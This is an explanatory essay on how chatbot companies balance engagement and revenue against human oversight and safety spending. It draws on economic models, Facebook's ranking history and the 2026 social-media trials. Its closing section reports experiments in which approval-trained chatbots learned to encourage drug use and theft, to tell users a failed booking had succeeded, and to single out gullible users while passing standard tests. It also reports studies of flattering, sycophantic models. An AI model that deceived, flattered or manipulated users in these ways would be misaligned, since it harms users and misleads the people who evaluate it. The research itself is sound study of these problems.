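# Engagement and responsibility at AI chatbot companies: what happens when growth competes with human oversight and safety spending

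## How chatbot companies make money and what human oversight involves

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language, using a statistical model trained on a very large body of text. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Its rivals include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. People use these products for help with homework, contracts and recipes, and some users express despair, delusions or plans to hurt someone. The companies therefore have to keep people using the product while also noticing and limiting the harm it does. Noticing and limiting harm takes staff, computing power and time, can delay a release, and sometimes makes the product less attractive. How much this work conflicts with keeping users depends partly on who pays the company and what they pay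 for.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, advertising, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from programmers who build OpenAI's models into their own software.

Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, put ChatGPT at about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom roughly one in twelve pays. The 100 million subscribers include those on business plans, and OpenAI has not given the split. Consumer subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so within a plan's limits, someone who sends fifty messages a day brings in no more revenue than someone who sends five, and costs more to serve. A company that relies on subscriptions therefore earns nothing directly from time spent, but it needs subscribers to renew, and few will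 renew a service they have stopped using.

Most users pay nothing, and in 2026 OpenAI began earning money from them through ads. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced ads for the free version and for Go, an $8-a-month plan, but not for more expensive plans. By the end of August, the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike. These run rates project recent income over twelve months, so one good shopping week inflates them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relayed a figure of roughly $50 billion for OpenAI's total run rate at the end of November.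 The pre-holiday advertising rate was about 4% of that total.

Advertising gives OpenAI only a partial incentive to hold ChatGPT users' attention. In most campaigns advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so a person who spends ten minutes choosing a suitcase is probably worth more to OpenAI than one who talks for three hours about loneliness. For its first test OpenAI also ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics, so under that rule the most worrying conversations earn no advertising money. Still, more visits mean more chances to show an ad, and OpenAI plans to add more ad formats and ways to buy ads. Advertising also depends on trust, since an ad beside an answer is worth little if users suspect that advertisers paid to influence the answer. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's replies, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact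 on consumer trust metrics" during the pilot, by the company's own measurements.

Google is also moving toward advertising in its chatbot. Its Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google was recruiting an engineering director to build ads into the app, using context from several messages to match a user with a product. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) links the plan to slowing growth in Google's existing advertising business. Meta AI is free inside apps funded by advertising, and in December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with it to choose the ads they see. As of 2025, xAI sold Grok mainly by subscription, and Character.AI offered a free service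 with ads alongside a monthly plan.

Business customers create different incentives. An employer who pays for a chatbot wants the work done, preferably quickly, and may cancel after a scandal or a leak. Sacra, a market-research firm, estimates that business customers provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic relies on them even more, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes the company as dominating the business market. Usage-based fees reward volume, but the customer gets an itemized bill and has good reason to question it.

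Chatbot companies also depend on investors because building these models costs so much. Forlini cites a projection that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. Investors pay for expected growth, so a user who brings in no money today can still raise the price at which a company sells its shares. But Landymore reported that after OpenAI's revenue stayed flat for two months, investors grew hesitant and the company, which plans a stock market listing in 2027, struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly wants its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of a larger user base. If so, the pressure has shifted from attracting users to earning more from existing ones.

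Selling mostly to businesses does not remove this pressure. Anthropic was in far better financial shape when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the company had $131 billion on hand and had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, writing for investors, played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

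### Engagement, retention and compulsion

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by things like visits, messages or time spent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If 1,000 people try a chatbot on a Monday and 300 of them use it the following Monday, its one-week retention is 30%.

OpenAI distinguishes between how long people use ChatGPT and how often they return. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success, and wrote that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder, a New York Times investigation reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. These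 accounts are compatible, because a company can work hard to bring users back without trying to lengthen each visit.

Return rates don't show whether people benefit from using a chatbot. Two people who open ChatGPT every evening both count as retained, even if one is studying for a nursing exam and the other has tried to stop, sleeps less than she used to, and asks each night for reassurance about the same fear. Use is valuable if the person is better off for it and would stand by it on reflection, and compulsive if they keep returning despite wanting to stop or getting worse. To tell these apart, researchers have to ask people how they are doing and follow them over time. OpenAI did not do this for emotional attachment until 2024. That year, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analyzed survey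 answers from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people.

Most ChatGPT use looks ordinary. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to label a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of use, while relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages and games and role play for 0.4%. This is decent evidence against the idea that ChatGPT mainly serves as a companion, but weaker evidence about compulsive use. Consumers were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% is about 50 million messages a day. The sample excluded people who gave their age as under 18, as well as banned accounts and deleted conversations, where trouble may be more common. Topic is also a poor guide to motive,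 since a woman's request for reassurance about a symptom might be classified as practical guidance.

### What happens to one worrying message

Human oversight covers all the points at which people can check, correct or stop what a chatbot or its maker's automated systems do. Suppose a man complains to ChatGPT for two hours, then writes that he will wait for his former manager in the parking lot on Friday with a knife. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the stages such a message would have gone through in August 2025.

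The first stage took place months earlier, when OpenAI trained the model. A model first learns to predict the next word of a text. In a second round of training, developers reward good replies and discourage dangerous ones, so the model should decline to help with the plan and try to calm the man down. This is the cheapest safeguard per conversation because it is part of how the model writes every reply. But it is least dependable in a long conversation like his, because parts of the safety training may degrade as the conversation grows, as OpenAI acknowledged.

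A classifier, a program that sorts messages automatically, then labels each message, for example as "possible violence" or "other". Someone has to decide how alarming a message must look before the program flags it. Lowering that threshold catches more real plans but also sends reviewers more messages from thriller writers and people venting about their boss. OpenAI has reported failures to block harmful content because its classifiers underestimated how serious the content was. The volume of messages makes the choice of threshold harder. If a classifier had flagged only one message in 100,000 in June 2025, it would still have produced about 26,000 flags a day.

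In human review, people read a conversation, usually one that a classifier has flagged, and decide what the company should do. At OpenAI, a small team trained in the company's usage policies reads conversations in which someone appears to be planning to harm others. If the classifier misses such a conversation, the team never sees it.

The reviewers may then escalate the conversation to someone who can act on it, or they may act themselves, for example by banning the account. A ban stops the man from using that account but doesn't protect the manager. If the reviewers judge that there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police, who could protect the manager.

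OpenAI handled threats of self-harm differently. ChatGPT would point the user to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and OpenAI did not refer these cases to the police, citing the unusually private nature of the conversations. OpenAI partly changed this approach within weeks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) reports that in late September OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced new protocols for escalating conversations about self-harm.

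All this is OpenAI's description of how the system should work. The company gave no figures for how many conversations the classifiers flagged, how many the team read, or how long a reader took to reach one, and without such figures an outsider can't tell a well-staffed system from a thin one. (Reading is expensive, which is one reason the numbers matter.)

### Reading for safety and reading to improve the model

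Companies also have people read chatbot conversations to improve their models. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, based on leaked internal documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but concedes that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

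Hundreds of people read the chats, but Project Lily contractors do so to judge ChatGPT's answers. Safety reviewers receive conversations because something in them looked dangerous, and they can act on the account. A contractor who read the messages from the man in the parking lot could mark the reply as poor, but would have no username to connect with the threat. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the size of the rating workforce about how quickly anyone responds to a person in danger.

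The rating work affects safety because it feeds back into training. The documents that Cox saw show contractors teaching ChatGPT not to present itself as human and to be less sycophantic, meaning less likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ratings can also make a model more sycophantic if they reward whatever pleases people in the moment, and OpenAI changed how it uses feedback after an over-agreeable ChatGPT update in April 2025. In *Project Lily*, Cornelißen (2026) reasonably answers the more alarmed reactions by pointing out that nobody hacked anything and that human rating is a standard part of training these models. The program's size and its use of real users' chats were new. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that those users did not understand that strangers might read their chats.

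### The dispute

*Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), a commentary on OpenAI, argues that "whenever user safety and growth come into conflict, growth wins". It says safety teams do useful work but have less influence than growth teams, because executives judge success by engagement and the company's valuation. It also calls "healthy engagement", OpenAI's phrase for its aim, a euphemism for a more flattering and more addictive product. The NYU center makes a milder version of the argument, that friendliness raises engagement and revenue much as it does on social media.

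OpenAI says its interests largely coincide with those of its users. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company watches return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to" (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times). By this reasoning, people who get real help will subscribe and stay, and people who feel manipulated will eventually leave.

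The critics make a very strong claim by saying "whenever", and the commentary relies heavily on the same New York Times reporting about a single company. OpenAI's accounts lend its argument some support, since subscriptions and business contracts reward usefulness more than hours of use. But the argument works best for the typical user, and the harm at issue falls on a small minority. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one weekly user in a thousand, that would be 1.2 million people. If they all quit, the number of weekly users would fall by a tenth of one percent, too little to notice on a growth chart. The charts would improve if some of them instead came back more often because of what was harming them.

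## What economic theory predicts, and how it fared in social media

A harm too small to show on a growth chart can still cost a company money, through lawsuits, fines, bad press or advertisers who leave. The company's spending on prevention depends on how that cost compares with the harm. Economists have studied this problem for about a century, mostly with factories and pollution in mind. Later models cover staff who neglect whatever their employer can't measure, companies that misread what their users want, and rivals that cut corners to get ahead. All of these problems can arise without anyone at the company being callous, and each may call for a different remedy. Social media companies faced the same pressures for more than a decade before ChatGPT, so their record is the best available check on the theory.

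### Harm that other people pay for

Suppose a firm spends s on safety, and H(s) is the monetary value of the harm its product still does at that level of spending. The firm pays for only a share ℓ of the harm, while users, their families and strangers bear the rest. The firm therefore chooses the s that minimizes its own cost, s + ℓH(s). Society would want the s that minimizes the total cost, s + H(s).

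If harm is H = 100/s, where s is safety spending, doubling the spending halves the harm. One more unit of spending prevents about 100/s² of harm and saves the firm ℓ times that amount. The firm stops spending when that saving falls to one unit, the cost of the extra spending, which happens at s = 10√ℓ.

| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Safety spending | Remaining harm | Spending plus harm |
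| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One quarter | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| One twenty-fifth | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 100 | 101 |

A firm that pays for a quarter of the harm it causes spends half of what society would want and does twice the harm. This is the right decision for the firm, because spending 5 costs it 10 in total, including its share of the harm, while spending 10 would cost it 12.5 and mostly benefit other people.

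The square root comes from the choice of 100/s, but the result has the same direction under any formula in which harm falls more and more slowly as spending rises. A bigger simplification is the assumption that the firm knows H. In practice, nobody knows how much harm another million dollars of review would prevent. The model also leaves out lost usage. If each dollar spent on safety also reduces usage enough to lose the firm $3 of profit, safety effectively costs four times as much, and the firm in the second row cuts its spending from 5 to 2.5.

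For a chatbot company, ℓ includes every loss the company itself bears, such as damages, fines, canceled subscriptions and harm to its reputation. The share probably varies a lot with the victim. A user who has a bad experience may cancel, but the former manager threatened in the parking lot may never have used ChatGPT. If he never did, the company loses nothing from him unless he or his family sues or the press reports the story.

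### Work that is hard to measure

Even executives who want to prevent harm have to get their staff to do it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others.

Suppose an engineer can spend the week either bringing users back or reducing harm in long conversations, and finds the two equally tiring. If an hour spent bringing users back earns a larger bonus, the engineer should spend the whole week on that. The company can check return rates on a dashboard every morning but may need months of surveys to detect harm in long conversations, so in practice the bonus will depend on return rates, and increasing it will make engineers neglect harm even more.

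Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even with a good measure of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. This works if people put reasonable effort into both tasks when nobody pays them to favor one, which seems plausible for many engineers but is an assumption. They also proposed splitting the job, so that some people do the measurable work for strong rewards and others do the rest on a salary.

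A separate safety team is one version of that split. It protects the safety staff's time but moves the measurement problem to someone above them, who still has to choose between their warning and the growth team's numbers. That person usually answers to investors, who see weekly users and revenue but not the harm that was prevented.

The argument is weaker where progress on one task also helps with the other. A model that gives fewer false answers is both safer and more useful, so an engineer trying to raise user return rates would have reason to reduce false answers.

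### When behavior misreports what people want

Both of those models assume that somebody knows what is good for users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption. It models a company that wants only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay on its platform.

They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

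In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. The considered side gets an average value v from each item it consumes and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user should leave, but with probability p the latest item appeals to the impulsive side, which moves on to the next one before the considered side can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". A visit then has two phases, a worthwhile one that lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a wasted one that lasts p/(1 − p) items. The user's expected benefit is

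(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

and the expected length of the visit is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p). If the expected benefit is negative, the considered side doesn't open the app at all.

For example, if v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and there is no moreishness (p = 0), the user looks at 5 items on average and gains 5. The platform can double the length of the visit in two ways. If it finds content that stays interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9, the user looks at 10 items and gains 10. If it leaves the quality unchanged and raises p to 5/6, the user also looks at 10 items but gains nothing. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares what they do, would show the same increase in session length for both.

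If the platform raises p any further, the visit has negative value for the user, who quits "cold turkey". In general, when a platform changes only moreishness, it sees engagement rise steadily until users quit, and the setting that maximizes engagement leaves them with zero benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that gets more enjoyable as it gets more moreish, which can benefit both the platform and the user. If v rises by 0.8p in the example above, moving p from 0 to 0.5 raises the user's gain from 5 to 6. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising while the user's gain falls. By the time engagement peaks at nearly 14 items per visit, the gain is back to zero.

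OpenAI decided to track whether people return instead of how long they stay. In the model, return visits are the better measure, because the user's considered side decides whether to come back. But a return shows only that the user gained something from visiting, whether a little or a lot. And if people also open the app on impulse, as many do with their phones, return visits have the same flaw as session length.

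The model assumes, without argument, that the considered self is the real one. This is debatable, because someone who plans to read philosophy every evening and watches comedy instead may have an unrealistic picture of a good evening. The model also ignores habit. In it, past use doesn't change how much users want the next item, so it probably understates the problem for people who are becoming dependent.

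### What rivals add

A company that bore all the harm it caused and measured it perfectly might still cut corners if a competitor would otherwise get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

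A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so it expects to gain seε/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so it expects to lose ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so every team settles at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if µ is at least en.

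With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to full safety with two teams and to 0.4 with five. Every team would prefer everyone to be more careful, but no team gains by being more careful alone.

In this model, more information about capabilities increases the danger. If every team can see every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a narrow lead means very little safety. Adding teams can increase or reduce the danger. It can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team that takes big risks becomes less likely to win.

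Armstrong and colleagues designed the model for a single race with one winner and a disaster that ruins everyone. The chatbot market has several winners at once, the companies compete again every few months, and most of the harms at issue fall on individual users. The 50% and 80% figures are therefore not forecasts for that market. The model's explanation of why companies cut safety still applies. A company compares the extra risk with what it would lose to a rival, and it loses more when customers can switch easily.

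### When safety and profit agree

The conflict in these models need not be permanent. Suppose customers prefer a safer product, so each dollar of safety work brings back b dollars in extra profit. Each dollar of safety then effectively costs the firm in the first model 1 − b dollars, and the firm spends 10√(ℓ/(1 − b)). If ℓ = 1/4 and b = 3/4, it spends 10, the amount best for society, without any lawsuit or law.

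This happens only if customers can recognize safety and want it. A hospital buying a chatbot for its staff can test it, ask for records and write penalties into the contract, but a lonely sixteen-year-old can't do any of that and may prefer the less safe version.

Liability affects ℓ directly. For it to work, victims must be able to prove what caused the harm, and damages must reflect the size of that harm. Liability must also influence the people who make decisions, which is difficult if a jury considers a feature five years after a product manager ships it.

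Repeat business is the condition companies mention most. It gives them good reason to prevent mediocre answers, where the harm to each user is about the size of the fee, but much less reason to prevent rare, severe harm. Suppose a subscriber who pays $20 a month, and would have stayed for two more years, quits after a breakdown to which the chatbot contributed. The company loses $480. If the breakdown cost the user and her family $20,000, ℓ is 2.4%.

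If common rules require every company to take the same precaution, none of them loses customers to a less careful rival by taking it. The race model allows for such agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend considering them when the danger is high. The rules have to cover the rivals that users would switch to, and somebody has to enforce them.

### Facebook's ranking changes

In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts in its News Feed to favor those likely to start conversations between friends and relatives over videos and news that people viewed passively. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, warned that time spent on Facebook would probably fall. Later that month he reported that showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. This is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a company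 always chooses whatever increases time spent.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, The Wall Street Journal, 2021) uses internal documents to describe what followed. Facebook had also been worried about a decline in comments and other interactions, and the new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and up to thirty for a substantial comment. People comment a lot when they are angry, and Facebook's own researchers warned that the formula rewarded outrage. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more negative material because of the formula.

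Facebook had replaced one measurable proxy for users' welfare with another, and publishers learned to produce what the new one rewarded. Staff proposed removing a part of the formula that boosted posts likely to spread through long chains of sharing, and the company removed it for political and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce interaction.

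*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, The New York Times, 2020) describes the clearest test, which came that year. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team trained a program to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down in the feed. Users then saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched that number, which the company calls sessions. The team then tried a weaker demotion. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, sessions did not fall, and Facebook approved the weaker version.

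This evidence is unusually direct because Facebook had a measure of users' considered judgment, which the platform in the Kleinberg model lacks, and knew how to act on it. It gave up part of the improvement to keep sessions where they were. The Times did not report how large the drop in sessions was, so outsiders can't tell how much usage the company was unwilling to lose. Users' ratings are also an imperfect measure of harm. People could easily rate an accurate report about a massacre as bad for the world, but hiding it would not obviously help them. The weaker version also did demote some of the material, which a company that cared only about usage would have had little reason to do.

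Facebook rejected the broader charge. One of its engineering executives told the Journal that people will exploit any ranking formula and that the company had a team working to limit this. In October 2021 Zuckerberg said it was illogical to claim that Facebook pushes angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside it. He also pointed out that the company had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site. The argument about advertisers is another instance of the customer condition, and it is partly persuasive. It would better explain why Facebook demotes the worst posts than why it chose the weaker demotion.

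Evidence from users also fits the theory. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers got people to stop using social media temporarily. Participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier, even though they had been choosing to use it every day.

### How the 2026 trials ended

For most of this history, social media companies paid for very little of the harm that critics attributed to them. That changed in 2026, when courts heard claims that the apps' design, rather than particular posts, had injured children.

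In March, a day apart, two juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The New Mexico jury found thousands of violations, with penalties of $375 million. According to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026), the judge added $567 million in August and ordered product changes, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta disagreed with the verdict.

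A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on Instagram and YouTube as a child, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. A judge refused Meta and Google a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026).

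The later Los Angeles cases had mixed results. One plaintiff settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta days before jury selection and received nothing from Meta, as Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* reported. In the next case, Meta settled during jury selection at the end of October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. All four companies settled the first case brought by a school district before its June trial date. The next of those trials should start in January 2027.

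In the largest case, four states put Meta on trial in Oakland in August over addictive design. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports his testimony that Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend the company's record when Meta settled in the second week. Law360 reported that the judge approved the deal the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the jury did not decide between Béjar's account and Mosseri's.

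Meta agreed to pay the states up to about $17 billion over ten years. That averages $1.7 billion a year, or a little under 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026) argues that the required design changes matter more than the money, and the first model supports this. A fixed payment for past harm stays the same whatever Meta does next year, so it doesn't alter the best level of safety spending. It affects future spending only if Meta and its rivals conclude that they will have to pay for new harm too.

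In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, calls Meta's settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". The timing supports his view, although California was also considering legislation at the time.

The design changes directly limit usage. Teenagers get a two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram that only a parent can lift, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours, with exceptions for direct messages. If YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures, the limit becomes one hour per app and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5.3 billion of the money also depends on those two companies adopting the measures and paying a matching sum. In its announcement, Meta (2026) explained these conditions by saying that when teenagers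 meet restrictions on one app, "they simply move to another".

That is the race model's argument, made by one of the competing companies. It is also convenient for Meta, which would like its competitors to carry the same burden. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the arrangement a bounty that a corporation pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. TikTok then settled with Alabama on product terms that Keller considers much weaker. Alabama gets $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, which gives the state a reason to recommend the weaker deal. Keller also objects that officials and companies negotiate these rules in private, so the users they affect, including children, cannot challenge them. Common rules can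 reduce the pressure to cut corners, but who writes them matters a great deal.

### Where chatbots differ

A social media feed chooses among posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot company trains the model that writes every reply and can make all the replies warmer, more flattering or quicker to suggest a break. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their comparison with a party starts to break down because no host can engineer chips to maximize how many of them people eat. Chatbot companies come closer to doing that than Facebook did, which is why researchers have tested in the laboratory what happens when developers optimize a model for approval.

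Another minute on Instagram costs Meta almost nothing and lets it show another ad, whereas heavy use by a chatbot subscriber on a flat plan raises the company's costs without raising its revenue. This should make chatbot companies less eager for long sessions than social media companies are, though advertising weakens the effect.

Chatbot companies also have better evidence of what their users want on reflection. Facebook had to survey users to learn which posts they regretted seeing, whereas people tell a chatbot outright that they should be asleep, that they want to stop asking about the same symptom, or that their marriage is suffering. A company could use these statements to distinguish valuable use from compulsive use, if it were willing to pay for the analysis and could do it without intruding on private conversations.

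How liability will compare is less clear. Outsiders can see a viral post, but usually only the user and the company can see a chat, so many harms may never come to light. When one does, the transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, which may make a case easier to prove than one about years of scrolling. US law also protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, but that defense is harder to apply when the company's own model wrote the words. Lawsuits and laws aimed at chatbots are now testing how far companies are liable, and the New Mexico judge's order against Meta already includes restrictions on AI chatbots.

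Switching between chatbots is also easier than switching between social networks. Someone who quits Instagram leaves friends behind, but a user who gets a refusal from ChatGPT can ask Grok the same question a minute later. An overcautious company can therefore lose customers the same day, while a chatbot's harmful habit may take months to drive anyone away.

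## Experiments on whether what keeps users also harms them

A chatbot company faces a conflict only if the features that increase use also harm users. If flattery or pleas to stay were harmless, the company could keep them, and if they didn't increase use, it could drop them without hurting growth. A proper test would give a feature to some people at random and withhold it from others, then measure how much each group uses the chatbot and how they fare over the following months. Few studies do all of this. One company has published good measurements of use but none of harm, and much of the academic evidence comes from people paid to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes.

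### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Chai is an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Chai engineers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues explain how to make these characters hold users' attention. Their chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A second, much smaller model scored the replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

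The engineers trained the scoring model on many examples of engaging and unengaging replies from the app's logs. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing. In another, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply. A third version required both. The engineers then ran A/B tests on new users, comparing each version with the chatbot without a scoring model.

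| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised that number to 13. Larger training sets lengthened conversations further, and Irvine and colleagues report gains of up to 70%.

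Predicting whether users would keep writing lengthened conversations the most, but predicting whether they would accept the reply did twice as much to bring them back a month later. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that tracking return visits is different from chasing time spent. It also suggests that people return to a chatbot that gives them what they asked for, though that may still be bad for them.

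The engineers also deliberately delayed the chatbot's replies. One extra second per reply shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. A safety check that delayed every reply would probably have a similar effect, even if it never blocked anything.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better or worse off. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot learns to do when developers train it on users' approval. The researchers started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and gave the chatbot's replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, they trained the chatbot to write more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

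Some of the simulated users wanted to take drugs or steal and approved of replies that encouraged them, and within a few rounds the chatbot was giving such replies. Other users reacted badly when told that the booking tool had failed to book their flight, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot would learn bad behavior if few users rewarded it. In this version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from what it had been told about them, gave them harmful advice, and behaved well with the other 98%.

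Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of the trip. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the harmful behavior. A company that relied on those tests and on average user ratings would have thought its product was improving.

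The main weakness is that the researchers invented the users. They decided that gullible people would reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people do. It does show that a model can learn in training to identify such people, if they exist and their gullibility shows in conversation. At ChatGPT's size, 2% of weekly users would be 24 million people.

Both papers used models that are primitive by 2026 standards. OpenAI had a milder version of the problem in a commercial product in April 2025, when it released an overly agreeable update that had done well in the company's A/B test. Researchers have since tested commercial models for the same tendency and studied its effects on real people.

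### Flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested eleven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the exact rates are out of date.

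In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people each discussed a past conflict from their own life with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Half used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified. Afterward, on a seven-point scale, that half rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other half did. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends, a drop of 10%.

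In the preprint of the same paper, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported that people in this experiment also rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Flattery therefore raised people's intention to return while making them less willing to repair a relationship, which is what a feature would have to do for use and welfare to conflict.

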